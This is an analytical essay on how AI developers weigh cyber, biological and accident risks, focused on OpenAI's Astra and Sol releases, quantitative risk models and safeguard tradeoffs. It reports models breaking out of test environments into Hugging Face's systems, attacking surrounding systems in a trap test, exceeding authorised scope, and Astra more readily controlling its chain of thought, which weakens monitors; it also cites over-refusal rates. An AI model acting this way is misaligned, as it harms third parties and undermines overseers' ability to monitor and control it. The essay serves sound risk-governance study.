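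OpenAI combined two of the imaginary developer's options, a general API for most functions and trusted access for the most dangerous ones. Its stated reason was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This tests whether one release plan is acceptable, but doesn't compare it with a longer delay or with giving more defenders full access from the start.

The evidence about accidents was mixed. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed a trap based on the test's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. (The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and zero for Astra on what seems to be a closely related test.) In the UK AI Security Institute's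 simulation, published after the release, Astra did worse than Sol.

Both results could be correct. A model may have learned to respect one kind of boundary but not another, and both tests removed safeguards that customers' versions have. (The Next Web reported that the Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.) But a developer that relied on only one test could be wrong about which model is more likely to cause an accident. OpenAI later added a note to its system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

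Astra is also harder to monitor. Monitors look for warning signs in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. When OpenAI instructed models to control the form or content of this reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of typical length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but part of the drop might come from monitors missing more. If a model misbehaves half as often but monitors miss twice the share of its misbehaviour, the amount that goes undetected stays the same.

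### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release on hold

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the accident scenario, since the tests concerned what the model might do without a malicious user. The tests measured the model's tendencies, whereas the Critical rating that led to restrictions on its predecessor measured capability.

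OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The paper describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

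Asking about access makes this process more like a comparison of options, because the same model might pass for staff use and fail for general release. The stages then work like a list of options ordered from least to most open, and roughly speaking, a company that follows the process chooses the most open one that passes. It doesn't need exchange rates between threats, provided it can judge each threat separately.

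But this kind of process treats holding back as the safe choice. In the imaginary developer's table, hold is the worst option under cyber misuse, because defenders go without the system. A review limited to whether a release is safe enough will miss that harm. OpenAI does mention defenders' needs, but as a reason to expand access after the safeguards have passed.

Despite the delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying subscribers and through its API in November, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Both have a Critical rating in cybersecurity and a High rating in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating in self-improvement. OpenAI responded to that rating with wider monitoring and stricter filters rather than withholding the model. Someone who knew only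 the ratings could not have predicted that OpenAI would hold back GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2.

### Converting harms into deaths or money

Quantitative risk modelling, a rival approach, tries to compare threats by expressing their harms in the same unit. Analysts break each threat into steps, estimate how much an AI system changes the probability of each step, and multiply through to get an expected number of deaths or an expected financial loss.

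*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a detailed recent example from the non-profit SaferAI, contains nine models of cyberattacks. For each, human experts and language models playing the part of experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. They base these estimates on AI systems' test results. A computer then simulates many combinations of values to show how uncertain the result is. Unlike a threshold, this method connects test scores to real harm.

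Suppose the imaginary developer's analysts use this approach to compare two harms of a general API. They estimate that the system will lead to ten more successful attacks on hospitals a year, each costing $40 million, for an expected annual loss of $400 million. They also estimate that it will raise the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 200,000 people by 0.05 percentage points, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. If the developer counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the expected annual loss from epidemics is $1 billion, two and a half times the loss from hospital attacks.

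The result depends on two very uncertain numbers, the increase in the chance of an epidemic and the value of $10 million per death. If the chance rises by only 0.005 percentage points, the biological loss is $100 million, a quarter of the cyber loss. If it rises by 0.5 points, the loss is $10 billion. The value per death acts as an exchange rate between scenarios, and no experiment can show that it is correct. The calculation also assumes that 200,000 deaths in one epidemic are 200,000 times as bad as one death. A developer that especially wanted to avoid a very large disaster would need a different utility function.

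The analysts could calculate the point at which the two losses are equal instead of defending an exact estimate. That point is 40 expected deaths a year, which corresponds to an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of an epidemic. The board could then ask biologists whether the increase is likely to be above or below that figure. If the biologists can't tell, the board at least knows which uncertainty prevents it from ranking the two harms.

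Mengesha warns that when uncertainty is deep, people planning around forecasts may be unable to agree on the assumptions, or may agree and become overconfident. He prefers robust decision making. This method doesn't require assigning each future a probability, but it still needs a credible simulation of a biological attack.

Test scores also may not measure the ability that a risk model assumes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether AI models can exploit known flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead took control of the program using a different flaw it remembered from the same period. A risk estimate based on this score would therefore count some memory as skill. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high for this reason, and it built a second test from more recent flaws.

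Quantitative models can also leave out harms that are hard to count, a complaint Heinzerling made about studies of life-saving regulation. These models are most convincing within cybersecurity, where companies have records of past attacks and their costs. Evidence about engineered epidemics is much scarcer, so comparisons between the two threats combine a reasonably well-supported number with a largely speculative one.

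### What makes a risk acceptable

Both approaches leave open how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how other industries usually handle this. An organisation first sets its criteria, such as a safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. It then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces any that are too high to an acceptable level. Ziosi and colleagues note that some emerging practices in AI don't fit this sequence well or may even undermine it, but they deliberately don't propose solutions.

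Ziosi and colleagues point out that international standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. They mainly use the second definition because frontier AI can endanger lives.

The definition matters when the developer compares trusted access with hold under cyber misuse. Helping defenders counts as an effect under the general definition, but it is less clear whether it counts under the safety definition. Analysts could include the attacks that defenders would have prevented as harm caused by holding back, or they could treat preventing those attacks as a lost benefit and leave it out. Two teams that agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether hold is the safest option.

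Critics have also complained that OpenAI's criteria are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Requiring sufficient safeguards places little limit on OpenAI, because it also decides what is sufficient. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (a kind of trial-and-error training) on their most advanced models. OpenAI aspires to bring this documentation up to the standard of a full safety case, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

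A person can sign a long document without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written paperwork make this more likely. They propose that decision makers state what they understand about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. Decision makers would also show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and would list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

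Part of this method is to look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the decision. One such assumption behind a common scale is that losing a billion dollars is equally bad in every scenario. This is probably false, but it may be true enough to rule out one option. The developer could check how far wrong that assumption would have to be before the ranking changed.

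Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company considering an AI coding agent, and on the argument that advanced AI will kill everyone. They found that it could be applied to both, and in the robotics case it led them to improve the safety argument and the system. They haven't yet given decision makers the tests of understanding they designed, so it is too early to say whether the method would catch an executive who had only skimmed the file.

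Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record their planned responses to a shared list of scenarios, including what would trigger each response and what resources they would commit. The registry could include combined threats that companies miss when they assess each category separately. It would make it harder for a company to choose its criteria after seeing the results, though it would not produce a common scale.

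### Safeguards with opposite effects

Some measures reduce one threat and increase another, or make it harder to deal with.

| Measure | Intended benefit | Possible cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More access for network defenders | Companies repair flaws sooner | Criminals may take over a trusted account |
| Stricter refusals | Attackers get less help | Defenders and researchers get less help, and tests may understate what a model can do |
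| Automatic monitoring that can stop a task | The system can do less damage outside its instructions | It may interrupt legitimate work, including the defence of a network |
| Keeping details of biological scenarios secret | Attackers learn less from published documents | Fewer outsiders can check the analysis |

OpenAI's own documents mention each of these drawbacks except the last, though OpenAI reports sharing its biological scenarios only with selected outsiders. In its tests of biology questions, safe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. Monitoring is a larger burden, and Constantin estimates its overhead at about 20% of computing.

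In the first row of the table, wider access helps both defenders and attackers. Analysts can often weigh these effects without an exchange rate, because both occur within the cyber scenario. They can estimate how many attacks wider access would prevent and how many it would make possible, and compare them on one scale. They need an exchange rate only when wider access also changes the results under biological misuse or accident.

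A company can sometimes prevent that by separating the functions. OpenAI runs one access programme for security researchers and another for life-science organisations, with different eligibility rules, so a security company can receive help with exploits without receiving help with viruses. Suppose the imaginary developer does the same, offering the general API to everyone but limiting sensitive biology to vetted laboratories, and the analysts score this version at 90, 80 and 60. It scores the same as the general API on cyber misuse and accidents, and higher on biological misuse. It also scores higher than the original trusted access in two scenarios and the same in the third. It therefore dominates both, and the developer no longer has to choose between them.

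Hold still scores 30 points higher on accidents, but the redesigned trusted access scores 60 and 15 points higher in the other two scenarios. The redesigned version ranks above hold as long as no scenario's points count for more than 2.5 times as much as another's. The limit for the original version was about 1.2 times. Developers still need to compare points across scenarios, but a much rougher comparison is now enough.

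The score of 80 depends on the biology filter working. If people get around it often enough to lower the score to 70, the new version still dominates the general API but not trusted access. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. Its other safeguards should stop some of the rest. Separation is also harder for accidents, because a fault in the system can affect customers of every kind. It is hardly possible with open weights, because anyone who has them can try to remove the refusals, and the developer can no longer decide who gets which functions.
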